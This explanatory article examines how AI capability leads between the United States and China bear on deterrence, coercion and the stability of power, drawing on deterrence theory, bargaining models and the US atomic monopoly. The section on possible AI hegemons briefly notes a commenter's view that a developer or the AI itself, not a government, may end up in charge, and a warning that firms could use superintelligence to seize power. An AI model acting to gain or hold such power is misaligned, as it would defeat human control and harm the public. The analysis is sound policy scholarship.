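# Capability gaps and deterrence between leading and following AI developers and states

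## What a capability lead is and how deterrence works

A capability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference in what two sides' AI systems can do, or in what each side can do with them. A lead is that gap measured as the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. The sides may be companies or states, and most writing on the subject treats the United States as the leader and China as the follower. Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by persuading it that the action would fail or would do it more harm than good. The practical question connecting leads to deterrence is what a state whose AI is six months, two years or ten years ahead can do to its rivals, and what they can no longer do to it.

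The question has become urgent because many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and some expect superintelligence, far beyond human ability, soon after. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers think whoever gets there first could dominate the world. They add that the idea that a race with China has already begun has taken hold in the United States, though they judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Other scholars expect a smaller advantage. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but argues that people easily overstate them.

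Calling AI competition a race is misleading because it suggests a finish line. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that there is no discrete threshold that would give the United States supremacy if it got there a week before China. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and a China that always stayed nearly level would probably remain a great power.

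### Four different gaps

"Ahead in AI" can refer to at least four things, and a state can lead in one while trailing in another.

The gap in models is the difference between the best systems each side's developers have built. It gets the most attention because developers publish test scores, although Rendall and colleagues warn that present methods of assessing AI are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. The gap in computing power is the difference in chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Two states with identical models are still unequal if one can run a million copies and the other ten thousand.

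Use across the economy is also a separate element, because a good model adds little to national strength until factories, laboratories and offices have reorganised their work around it. Sceptics of rapid change stress that new ideas pass slowly through procurement and production. The last element is fielded military force, meaning the weapons, sensors, command systems and trained units that use AI. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that works through military capabilities but is not one itself. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) criticises the common assumption that military organisations adopt powerful systems as those systems are developed.

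A short lead in models may not give the leader a lead in military force, because the follower may put new models to use faster. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in models, and each side needs five years to turn a new model into working forces. The leader's units then get each improvement six months earlier, a modest advantage. If the follower needs only four years, its units get the improvement six months before the leader's do. A ten-year lead in models would outlast a one-year difference like this.

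Which gap matters also depends on the threat. An attack on computer networks needs software and computing power but few new factories, so a lead in models could become a lead in cyber operations fairly quickly. Weisiger also finds it most plausible that AGI would greatly outperform people in this area. A drone war also depends on production, because armies lose equipment fast when both sides have heavy firepower. He argues that the rate at which a country can replace its machines would limit even a military that had absorbed AGI successfully.

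### Companies hold the models, states make the threats

Private firms rather than militaries build the most advanced AI, and they can lose their lead in ways that a government does not control, through theft of a model or imitation by a competitor. Firms do not make military threats, so a state that wants to use a firm's model to deter or coerce others has to acquire the capability, put it to use and make threats based on it. Lonergan points out that any such strategy will depend on the cooperation of firms whose interests may differ from the government's, and that foreign governments may try to deter the firms themselves.

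*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that this separation between AI companies and the US government offers little protection. The government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent, and its defence department has already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It could also draw the companies closer in future. Even if it did neither, rivals might believe that it had, and that belief matters as much for deterrence as the contracts do. DeepMind, for example, is a London company owned by the American group Alphabet. After it built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

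### Threats and assurances

Deterrence theory took shape in the early nuclear age, and two of its founders, Thomas Schelling and Glenn Snyder, supplied most of its vocabulary. Snyder distinguished defence, which reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, from deterrence, which influences the enemy's intentions. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* therefore treats deterrence as psychological. A weapon the enemy doesn't know about may be an effective defence without deterring anyone.

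Snyder also distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs whatever the attack might gain. He conceded that the distinction is not absolutely sharp, since a strong defence also inflicts losses on the attacker. In Yamashita's account of Snyder, the defender is likely to carry out a denial threat, because armies resist invasions anyway, and the attacker can estimate its losses from public information about the forces in its way. Punishment threatens far more damage, but the defender may hesitate to inflict it if the attacker can hit back just as hard.

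AI makes part of that contrast less clear. Analysts can count tanks more easily than they can estimate what a model will do in the first week of a war, and a government that demonstrates a secret cyber capability risks losing it. Denial appealed to Snyder because the attacker could work out for itself that it would lose, and that may not be true of denial that relies on AI.

Both methods can also protect AI itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AGI facilities into denial, punishment and positive inducements. Denial includes hardening or hiding the facilities. It also includes the ability to keep working after an attack, which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend for the whole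 American AI industry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Punishment is harder to threaten credibly when a government may not be able to identify the attacker. The source of a missile strike on a data centre is obvious, but the source of sabotage or a cyberattack may not be.

Compellence is the use of threats to make another side change what it is doing. "Do not attack our data centres" is a deterrent demand, while "shut down your data centres" and "withdraw your troops" are compellent ones. Lonergan, following Schelling, distinguishes the two by whether the threat is meant to preserve the status quo or change it. Deterrence has failed once the other side uses force, but a compellent strategy may itself include limited force. The distinction is partly a Western convention, and Russian strategists tend to see a continuum.

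A threat of either kind has to be credible, meaning the other side believes the threatener would carry it out. Capability alone does not make a threat credible. Nuclear-armed states have often been able to destroy an opponent, but a threat to do so over a minor quarrel would not have been believable. States therefore send costly signals, such as mobilising troops, that a bluffing government would be less willing to send.

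A threat to punish an attack works only if it comes with an assurance that restraint will be rewarded, or at least not punished. A state that expects to suffer whether it complies or not has no reason to comply. Lonergan suggests that fast, autonomous weapons may make threats of punishment more believable but weaken assurance, because the threatened state cannot be sure that anyone could stop a strike in time. A large capability lead may have the same effect on a larger scale, because a stronger leader has less need to bluff, but others find it harder to trust its promises of good behaviour.

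### The basic condition, with numbers

In its simplest form, deterrence holds when the attacker's probability of success multiplied by its gain is less than the cost it expects:

*p* × *G* < *F* + *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds, *G* the gain from success and *F* the losses from the fighting itself. *D* is the damage from punishment and *q* the probability that the defender inflicts it, so *q* measures credibility. All the values are the attacker's estimates. Denial works by lowering *p*, and punishment works by raising *D* or *q*.

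Yamashita reproduces another version of the formula, by the political scientist Alexander George, *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, in which *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the cost to the aggressor, *R* the damage it risks and *B* its benefit. George's formula uses only one probability because it assumes that the aggressor either suffers retaliation or collects the benefit. But an AI lead could change the odds of battlefield success without changing the odds of retaliation, or the reverse, which is a reason to give each its own probability.

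Suppose a follower is considering seizing a disputed island that the leader protects. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. At rough parity in AI, the follower gives itself an even chance of success (*p* = 0.5) and values the island at 100. It expects to lose 20 in the fighting and sees a 40 percent chance that the defender would then inflict punishment worth another 50. The expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the expected loss is 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40, so the attack looks worthwhile.

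If the defender has a substantial AI lead, its better surveillance and drones cut the follower's chance of success to 0.3. Its better cyber weapons raise the possible punishment to 80. The defender also expects to lose less in the exchange that follows, so the follower puts the chance of punishment at 0.6. The follower's expected gain falls to 30 and its expected cost rises to 68, which deters it from attacking the island.

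But the lead itself has also become a target. Suppose the follower sees a 50 percent chance that the leader will one day use its AI to destroy the follower as an independent power, a loss the follower values at 500. An attack that ended the lead would then be worth 250 to it. With the same chance of success and the same costs, the expected gain is 75 against a cost of 68, so the follower attacks. If the leader can reassure the follower enough to lower that estimate to 40 percent, the expected gain drops to 60 and deterrence holds again, without any extra weapons.

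| Situation | Chance of success × gain | Expected cost | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity; the target is the island | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40 | No |
| AI lead; the target is the island | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 | Yes |
| AI lead; the target is the lead, fear at 50 percent | 0.3 × 250 = 75 | 68 | No |
| AI lead; the target is the lead, fear at 40 percent | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 68 | Yes |

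### Secure second strike and decisive strategic advantage

The same condition applies to an attack by the leader, where nuclear weapons are the largest factor. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When a magazine reprinted Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an early classic on the subject, its editor explained that deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after an attack rather than those it has beforehand. States protect these weapons by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a rival could undermine a second strike in three broad ways: destroying the whole arsenal at once, cutting the communications through which leaders order a launch,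 or building missile defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles.

Suppose an AI leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a war against a nuclear-armed follower and values victory at 400, while the follower's second strike would do damage of 10,000. The expected gain is 360, so even ignoring losses from the fighting itself, the attack makes sense only if the leader puts the chance of retaliation below 3.6 percent. This is why Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in the same interview, described nuclear weapons as an upper bound on coercion. He noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot force Russia to concede on matters Russia considers vital. Below that bound, a lead gives more room for coercion. Snyder and later Robert Jervis observed that a stable balance at the level of all-out nuclear war can leave each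 side freer to provoke the other at lower levels of violence.

A lead that would escape these limits is called a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority, in technology and other respects, large enough to bring its holder "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. How much superiority is needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today.

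Coates, cited by Patell and Guest, gives a later and stricter definition, which requires that a state be able to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Bostrom's wording does not mention permanence. Coates concludes that, for technical reasons, sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to confer such an advantage. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding conditions to hold at once. Patell and Guest listed the paper as forthcoming in February 2026, and no published version seems to have appeared by October, so the argument for this conclusion is not yet public. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the opposite view, that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm another.

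A capability lead can give a state an advantage over its rivals without letting it dominate the world. Mateusz describes a United States that could win a war with China, though with heavy losses, or bargain from a stronger position, but could not dictate terms. Any realistic lead may well be this limited.

### What a lead can do to the peace

A lead can deter, as in the island example. This is the optimistic argument for staying ahead, and it is part of an older dispute over whether preponderance (a large superiority in power) or hegemony (a lasting ability to set the rules) keeps the peace better than parity.

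A capability lead can also tempt the leader to coerce its rivals. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a scenario in which the first country with AGI could win any conventional war and is therefore inclined to strike before its rivals catch up, though it adds that nuclear arsenals would still be an obstacle. Coercion short of war is easier to imagine, since the leader may only have to hint at what it could do. Weisiger doubts that even this would gain the leader much. The United States had ample military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not install the governments it wanted.

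Finally, a lead can provoke the follower. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that if the United States were clearly heading towards overwhelming military superiority, China might have reason to stop it by force while it still could. Scholars call a war started for this reason a preventive war.

The same lead can have all of these effects at once, on different issues or as different people perceive it, and what leaders believe about it may matter more than what it can actually do. Mueller worries that a government could attack out of fear of a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Weisiger expects the pursuit of military AI to be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Rendall and colleagues are less reassured, because AI capabilities cannot be counted and each side may therefore estimate the balance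 differently. Two governments could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

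## Whether unequal power keeps the peace

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether war is less likely when the strongest states are roughly equal, as the balance-of-power school holds, or when one is far ahead, as the preponderance school holds. Both schools formed their views by studying armies, alliances and industrial growth, and they give opposite answers about whether a large American lead in AI would make war with China less likely.

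### The argument for parity

Balance-of-power theory assumes that no world government protects weak states from strong ones. A state that grows much stronger than the others therefore threatens all of them, whatever its intentions, and they respond by arming themselves or allying against it. Parity restrains every state, because one that attacks an equal can expect to meet about as much force as it brings. The best-known modern version of the theory is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) quotes Arnold Wolfers, who thought such a balance might protect peace better over time than the dominance of any one state, however peaceful that state seemed.

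Waltz separately argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with many. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) attributes the difference to information, since two superpowers can follow each other's actions fairly easily, while complicated alliances among many states leave everyone less sure of the balance of power.

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, but they are far from equal. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. All other countries combined, including China, therefore had a third of the American total. Balance-of-power theory relies on weaker states being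 able to outweigh the strongest by combining, which they could not have done in computing power. They could still have combined other resources, including armies, markets and the machines that make advanced chips.

### The argument for preponderance

A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that unequal power keeps the peace. In a passage Powell quotes, he wrote that "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed this power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They described a world hierarchy led by a dominant state whose rules favour itself and its friends. In their theory, the danger of war arises when a large state that dislikes those rules grows nearly as strong as the dominant one. Near-equality alone does not lead to war. Germany approached Britain's strength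 before 1914 and fought it, but the United States overtook Britain in the same era without a war. The theory's usual explanation is that Americans were fairly content with the order Britain had built.

The theory is weaker at explaining when war starts. A growing challenger could wait until it was clearly ahead, and a dominant state that sees a challenger rising has a reason to fight a preventive war long before the two are equal.

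Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains how such an order decays. The winner of a great war becomes the hegemon and arranges territory, influence and trade to match the balance of power at the time. Those arrangements stay the same while economies grow at different rates and the hegemon spends more and more to run the system. Eventually a state becomes much stronger than its place in the order reflects, and another great war decides who sets the new rules. Hegemonic stability theory, which draws on this account, predicts the least conflict while the hegemon is still clearly the strongest state.

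The collapse of the Soviet Union left a single superpower, which gave both schools a new case. William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that the United States was so far ahead in every kind of power that no state would try to compete for first place. Any state in Europe or Asia that tried would alarm its neighbours before it troubled the distant United States. Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) accepts that a single superpower makes war among great powers unlikely. But Monteiro expects the superpower to fight smaller states that resist it and have no other great power to protect them. Between 1991 and 2003 the United States went to war with Iraq twice, with Yugoslavia over Kosovo and with the Taliban government of Afghanistan. If Monteiro is right, an AI lead large enough to deter China could still bring more wars elsewhere.

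### Bargaining over what power is worth

Unequal power has two opposing effects. A weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand, which Organski emphasised, but the stronger state knows this and demands more, as Wolfers stressed.

Bargaining theory treats war as a failure to agree. Since fighting destroys things that both sides value, some division must exist that both would prefer to war, and a stronger state can get a more favorable one. Lake and Wan conclude that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is. War happens when states can't reach a settlement, often because they hide their strength and bluff about their willingness to fight. A state may also doubt that its rival will keep the deal after growing stronger.

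In Powell's version, two states bargain over a territory. State 1 holds a share *q* and has probability *p* of winning the whole territory in a war. It prefers war to the present division if *p* − *c*₁ > *q*, where *c*₁ is its cost of fighting as a fraction of the territory's value. State 2 makes the corresponding comparison. Because war is costly for both, at most one can prefer it to the present division.

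Suppose the states hold equal shares of the territory, but State 1's chance of winning a war, *p*, has risen to 0.8. State 2 must decide how much to concede, knowing only that State 1's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If State 2 offers a total share *x*, State 1 attacks whenever its cost is below 0.8 − *x*, so the chance of war is also 0.8 − *x*. A bigger offer lowers that risk but may give up more territory than necessary. State 2's best offer is *p* − (1 − *c*₂)/2, where *c*₂ is its own cost of fighting. If that is less than State 1 already has, State 2 concedes nothing. When *c*₂ is 0.6, State 2 offers 0.6 of the territory and runs a 20 percent risk of attack. When *c*₂ is 0.2, it concedes nothing and runs a 30 percent risk.

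Averaged over all the costs State 2 might have, the probability of war depends only on the mismatch *d* between power and benefits, meaning the size of the difference between *p* and *q*:

probability of war = *d* − *d*² (for *d* up to 0.5, and 25 percent beyond that)

| State 1's share of the territory | Even power (*p* = 0.5) | State 1 stronger (*p* = 0.7) | State 1 much stronger (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
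| 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 16% | 0% |

Neither school's prediction holds. Equal power is safe when the two states have equal shares of the territory and dangerous when one has most of it. A very strong state is peaceful if it already has nearly everything it could win. The percentages depend on the assumption about costs, but Powell shows that under a wide range of other assumptions, war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of power, as long as neither state enjoys taking risks. He notes that this result resembles Gilpin's argument.

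Other models give other answers, depending on how they treat each state's demands. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found war least likely under preponderance, but in the version of their model that gave this result, domestic politics fixes each state's demands in advance. In an early model by James Fearon, one state seizes what it wants and leaves the other to accept the loss or fight, and the balance of power makes no difference to the likelihood of war. Preponderance therefore looks safest if one assumes that a state does not demand more as it grows stronger. Whether an AI leader would keep its demands unchanged depends on its politics as much as its technology.

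In Powell's model, the probability of war is zero if the mismatch is smaller than the least harm that war could do to either side. Nuclear weapons greatly increase that minimum harm, so two nuclear powers could probably remain at peace despite a large mismatch. The model's main weakness for a study of AI is that it holds the balance of power fixed. Powell (2006) later found that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot commit itself to today's terms.

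### What the record of wars shows

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on wars since 1815, usually by comparing pairs of states, or dyads. They tend to score each state's strength with an index of its population, industry and military resources, then take the ratio of the two scores.

Early studies of great powers and pairs of states disagreed. Powell cites Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss, who found parity safer between 1815 and 1965, and William Moul, who found preponderance safer among the European great powers between 1815 and 1939. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found parity safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Two other studies found no significant relation, and Edward Mansfield found war least likely when power was either very equal or very unequal. Great powers also fight each other too rarely to provide much data. Levy (2017),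 in *War and Peace*, reports an average of one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries and finds that such wars have become less frequent.

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) avoids the shortage of cases by studying all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Bremer took seven conditions that scholars had linked to war, including rough equality of power, and found that each alone was generally associated with war. When he analysed them together, sharing a border mattered most, followed by the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of democracy. The absence of overwhelming preponderance came fifth, ahead of the presence of a major power. Bremer therefore credits preponderance with some effect on peace, but a smaller one than distance or form of government, and an AI lead would not change the distance between the United States and China.

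Observations of the same two countries in successive years are also not independent, since a pair at peace this year will probably be at peace next year. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) reexamined Bremer's study with newer data, by which time journals had come to expect statistical controls for this dependence.

Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, objects that most such studies neglect size. Large, powerful countries have more reasons to quarrel and more means to fight, including at longer distances. He borrows the gravity model, in which the attraction between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with distance, and finds that size and distance predict conflict better than any other variable in studies of this kind. Unequal power still seems to reduce conflict within a pair of countries, but the risk rises when one grows stronger and the other's power stays the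 same.

An example with invented numbers helps show how these findings fit together. Take three pairs of states with strengths of 10 and 10, 100 and 10, and 100 and 100. The unequal pair might fight less often than the two strong states but more often than the two weak ones. Comparing the unequal pair with the two strong states makes preponderance look peaceful, but if one of two weak states grows from 10 to 100, the risk of conflict between them rises. An AI lead would be this kind of one-sided growth, so on Hegre's evidence it should raise the risk of conflict. However, Hegre studied ordinary national size and power, and a lead that existed mainly in software might have a different effect.

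Most of these studies also left out the division of benefits, the other half of Powell's mismatch. He suggested that this omission might explain why their results conflict. *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), by William Reed and colleagues, reported support for his argument, finding that conflict is more likely where power and benefits diverge. But benefits are much harder to measure than power, since no index records how satisfied a government is with its borders and influence.

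Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, goes further and doubts that parity causes conflict at all. States tend to form in regional clusters under similar conditions, so neighbours start out with similar strength, and their relative strength then changes little. Those conditions may also have left them with quarrels. Once Gibler accounted for them, the statistical link between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between parity and wars over the same period. If relative power has hardly changed in most pairs of states, the historical record contains few examples of the sudden change that an AI breakthrough might cause.

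All these studies face a selection problem, because they count wars and disputes but not surrenders. Powell's model shows how much they could miss. If each side knew exactly what losses the other would suffer from fighting, his two states would never go to war, whatever the balance of power. Suppose they hold equal shares, State 1 would win a war with probability 0.9, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the total being divided. State 2 would then give up three-fifths of its half to avoid a war, raising State 1's share from 0.5 to 0.8, and a count of wars would not record the concession. Organski's remark that the stronger side need not fight raises the same problem, since its rival may have given in. A low rate of war between unequal states is good news for anyone whose only aim is to avoid war, but it is little evidence that the weaker side is content, and it does not guarantee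 that the weaker side will give way again if the next demand is larger.

### Theories of slow change and a fast technology

Power transition theory suits AI in one respect. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in August, points out that the theory already explains national power as the product of population, economy and political capacity. Analysts can therefore treat a general-purpose technology that acts on all three as something that changes how fast states rise and fall, rather than as one more weapon. The argument is conceptual, and the preprint does not test it. It agrees with a February 2026 paper from OpenAI, based partly on interviews with former American defence secretaries and national security advisers. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, summarises that paper as arguing that AI will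 matter most through the foundations of national power, more than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

The theories disagree about which AI future to fear. The table assumes that present arrangements roughly match present power, which Chinese leaders might dispute.

| Theory | If the American lead grows | If China closes the gap | What it assumes about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | China and others arm and seek allies | War becomes less likely | Others have time to respond |
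| Power transition | War becomes less likely | War becomes more likely if China is dissatisfied | Power shifts over decades |
| Bargaining | Risk rises until terms move in America's favour | Risk rises until terms move in China's favour | Terms can keep up with power |

In bargaining theory, the speed of a shift in power matters most. Suppose that in a war each side would lose the equivalent of at least 5 percent of what they are disputing, and that one side's chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points. If the rise comes in ten steps of two points, and the terms are adjusted after each step, the gap between power and terms never becomes large enough to justify a war. If it comes all at once, the gap is four times each side's minimum loss, and fighting may be worthwhile. Governments can revise trade rules or spheres of influence over a generation, but they would struggle to do so in the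 two years that a rapid AI advance might allow. The weaker side might also refuse to concede anything if it expected another demand soon afterwards.

A fast rise by an already dominant state also differs from the main case in power transition theory, in which a challenger catches up. Under that theory, the rise would be reassuring because the challenger falls further behind. It would be dangerous under Powell's model, because the leader now has more power than its share of benefits reflects and may want to renegotiate. The historical record contains too few abrupt changes to show which of the two is right about AI.

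### Could AI produce a hegemon?

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong post, applies balance-of-power reasoning to states and companies. It defines an AI hegemon as an entity that uses superintelligence to gain so much economic or political power that no rival or coalition can constrain it. To become one, an entity must reach the point where its power sustains itself, which the post calls escape velocity, before others can recognise the threat, organise and respond.

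The post uses Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, all failed conquerors, as evidence. Each expanded quickly at first because its opponents could not coordinate in time. When the expansion slowed, unlikely coalitions formed, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The post concludes that a quick transition to superintelligence would probably make the United States a hegemon, while one that took decades would give China and the middle powers many chances to join forces. It adds that even a ten-year transition would make a hegemon of any kind much less likely.

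A would-be hegemon in AI has an advantage over those of the past, because rivals may be slower to recognise what it is doing. Everyone could see Napoleon's armies cross a border, but progress inside a data centre is harder for outsiders to see or interpret. The computing power available to a coalition also limits how much it could achieve by catching up, so its members might have to use sanctions, sabotage or force instead, which carry their own dangers.

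Segal also thinks the outcome depends on how the technology develops. If better models keep needing enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and AI starts to improve itself, the gap could widen until middle powers can never close it. These countries are betting that progress will be slower and that using AI across their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal regards superintelligence itself as uncertain.

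Companies could conceivably become hegemons too. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He warns that if the leading firms achieved superintelligence, they could seize power by launching cyberattacks, wielding political influence or building new weapons. Tom Davidson, interviewed for ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at perhaps 50 percent. He fears that companies could then use the technology to undermine democracy, and that governments could take it over for authoritarian ends.

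A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that large organisations have historically lost efficiency as they grew because people with different interests are hard to coordinate. The commenter thinks copies of one AI, or several AIs from one company, may coordinate far better than people do or than AIs from different companies. If so, a leading developer could keep growing past the size at which earlier firms and empires became unmanageable. Another commenter doubts that a government would be in charge at the end of a fast transition, and thinks the developer or the AI itself is more likely to be.

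States have so far shown that they can resist AI companies. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though the American military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as a sign that the balance of power between firms and the state is unsettled in the United States, whereas in China the Communist Party is clearly in command. The LessWrong post presents Anthropic's ability to prevail in such disputes as evidence of something unprecedented. It also describes price cuts by Meta and an industry alliance supporting openly released models as an early coalition against Anthropic. That evidence is weak, because companies also cut prices and form alliances against successful competitors in ordinary markets. Firms also depend on states physically. Their data centres stand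 on a government's territory and use that country's electricity, and a firm would have to overcome police and soldiers before it could ignore that government.

### Hegemony and its limits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, the world might become unipolar, at least for a time. He thought the United States might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI could help build better AI.

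The United States has been in a unipolar world before, and it often failed to get its way. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but it withdrew from Somalia after losing soldiers there and did little about Russia's war in Chechnya. In 1998 it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force without American ratification. In each case the United States had far more power than the states that defied or ignored it, but it was unwilling to accept the consequences of using that power or had no practical way to use it.

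AI might remove some of these limits. Robots could let a government risk fewer soldiers in a distant country, and faster growth would reduce the cost of foreign commitments relative to the economy. Both effects would make a hegemon more willing to act in places it used to ignore, leading to more of the small wars that Monteiro describes. The argument from the 1990s is also weaker if superintelligence arrives quickly and gives one side abilities that no earlier hegemon had.

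Other limits come from how foreign governments react, and better models would do less to remove those. Besides armed force, American influence after 1945 relied on alliances, foreign aid and institutions that many countries found useful. A sudden AI lead would supply none of these by itself, and it could frighten allies as much as enemies. China and the Soviet Union were allies in the 1950s, with the Soviet Union much the stronger, but by 1969 their troops were fighting on the border. An American government that had lost its partners' trust could still threaten them, but it would have to watch and coerce countries that used to cooperate voluntarily.

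## What much stronger states have gained from threats

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During those four years, the Soviet Union conceded little and did several things that Washington strongly opposed. This suggests that a four-year lead over a main rival, even in a technology whose importance is obvious, does not let a state dictate to others.

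### The American atomic monopoly

American leaders hoped the bomb would help them in negotiations. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more accommodating about Eastern Europe. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and made no concessions. The following year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, inspect every country's facilities and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and continued its bomb project.

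Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American diplomatic pressure, but Iran had also promised Stalin an oil concession. President Harry Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

In Europe, Stalin acted much as he might have without an American bomb. Communist governments took power across Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman did not threaten to reopen them with atomic weapons. He sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet pilots harassed the transport planes but did not set out to shoot them down, so the American atomic monopoly may have helped deter a larger attack even though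 it did not prevent the blockade. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, since his country was still recovering from the Second World War.

Washington may have gained so little because it had very few bombs. It owned two at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in the middle of 1948. None was ready for use, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. About thirty bombers could carry them, and these were slower than the new jet interceptors. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Most of the four-year monopoly had passed before the United States could produce bombs in quantity,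 so its usable lead was much shorter.

Another explanation is that American leaders never seriously wanted to use the monopoly in this way. They cut the armed forces from about twelve million in 1945 to about one and a half million in 1947, and Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands. A few air force officers, and public figures such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, talked of threatening or fighting the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the government never adopted the idea. The government would have had to persuade a tired public to support attacking a recent ally.

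The small stockpile and the lack of will are hard to separate as explanations, since the stockpile was small partly because the government had not made it a priority. But before 1948, even a president determined to coerce Moscow would have had few weapons to threaten it with, so a lack of will can be the main explanation only for the last year or so of the U.S. nuclear monopoly.

An AI leader might not face the same delay. A developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas the Americans had to make plutonium for each bomb. If the shortage of bombs protected Moscow, the 1940s give a follower in AI little reason to feel safe, at least where software alone can do the damage. If the Americans held back for political reasons, the case is more reassuring, although a different government might choose differently.

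The end of the monopoly was also easier to detect than a change in the AI balance would be. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts how American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the Soviet test. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not believe the monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. According to the essay, neither side is likely to have an equivalent test for superintelligence. Without one, a leader could keep making threats after losing its advantage, or a follower could reject a threat because it doubted an advantage that was real.

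### How often threats succeed

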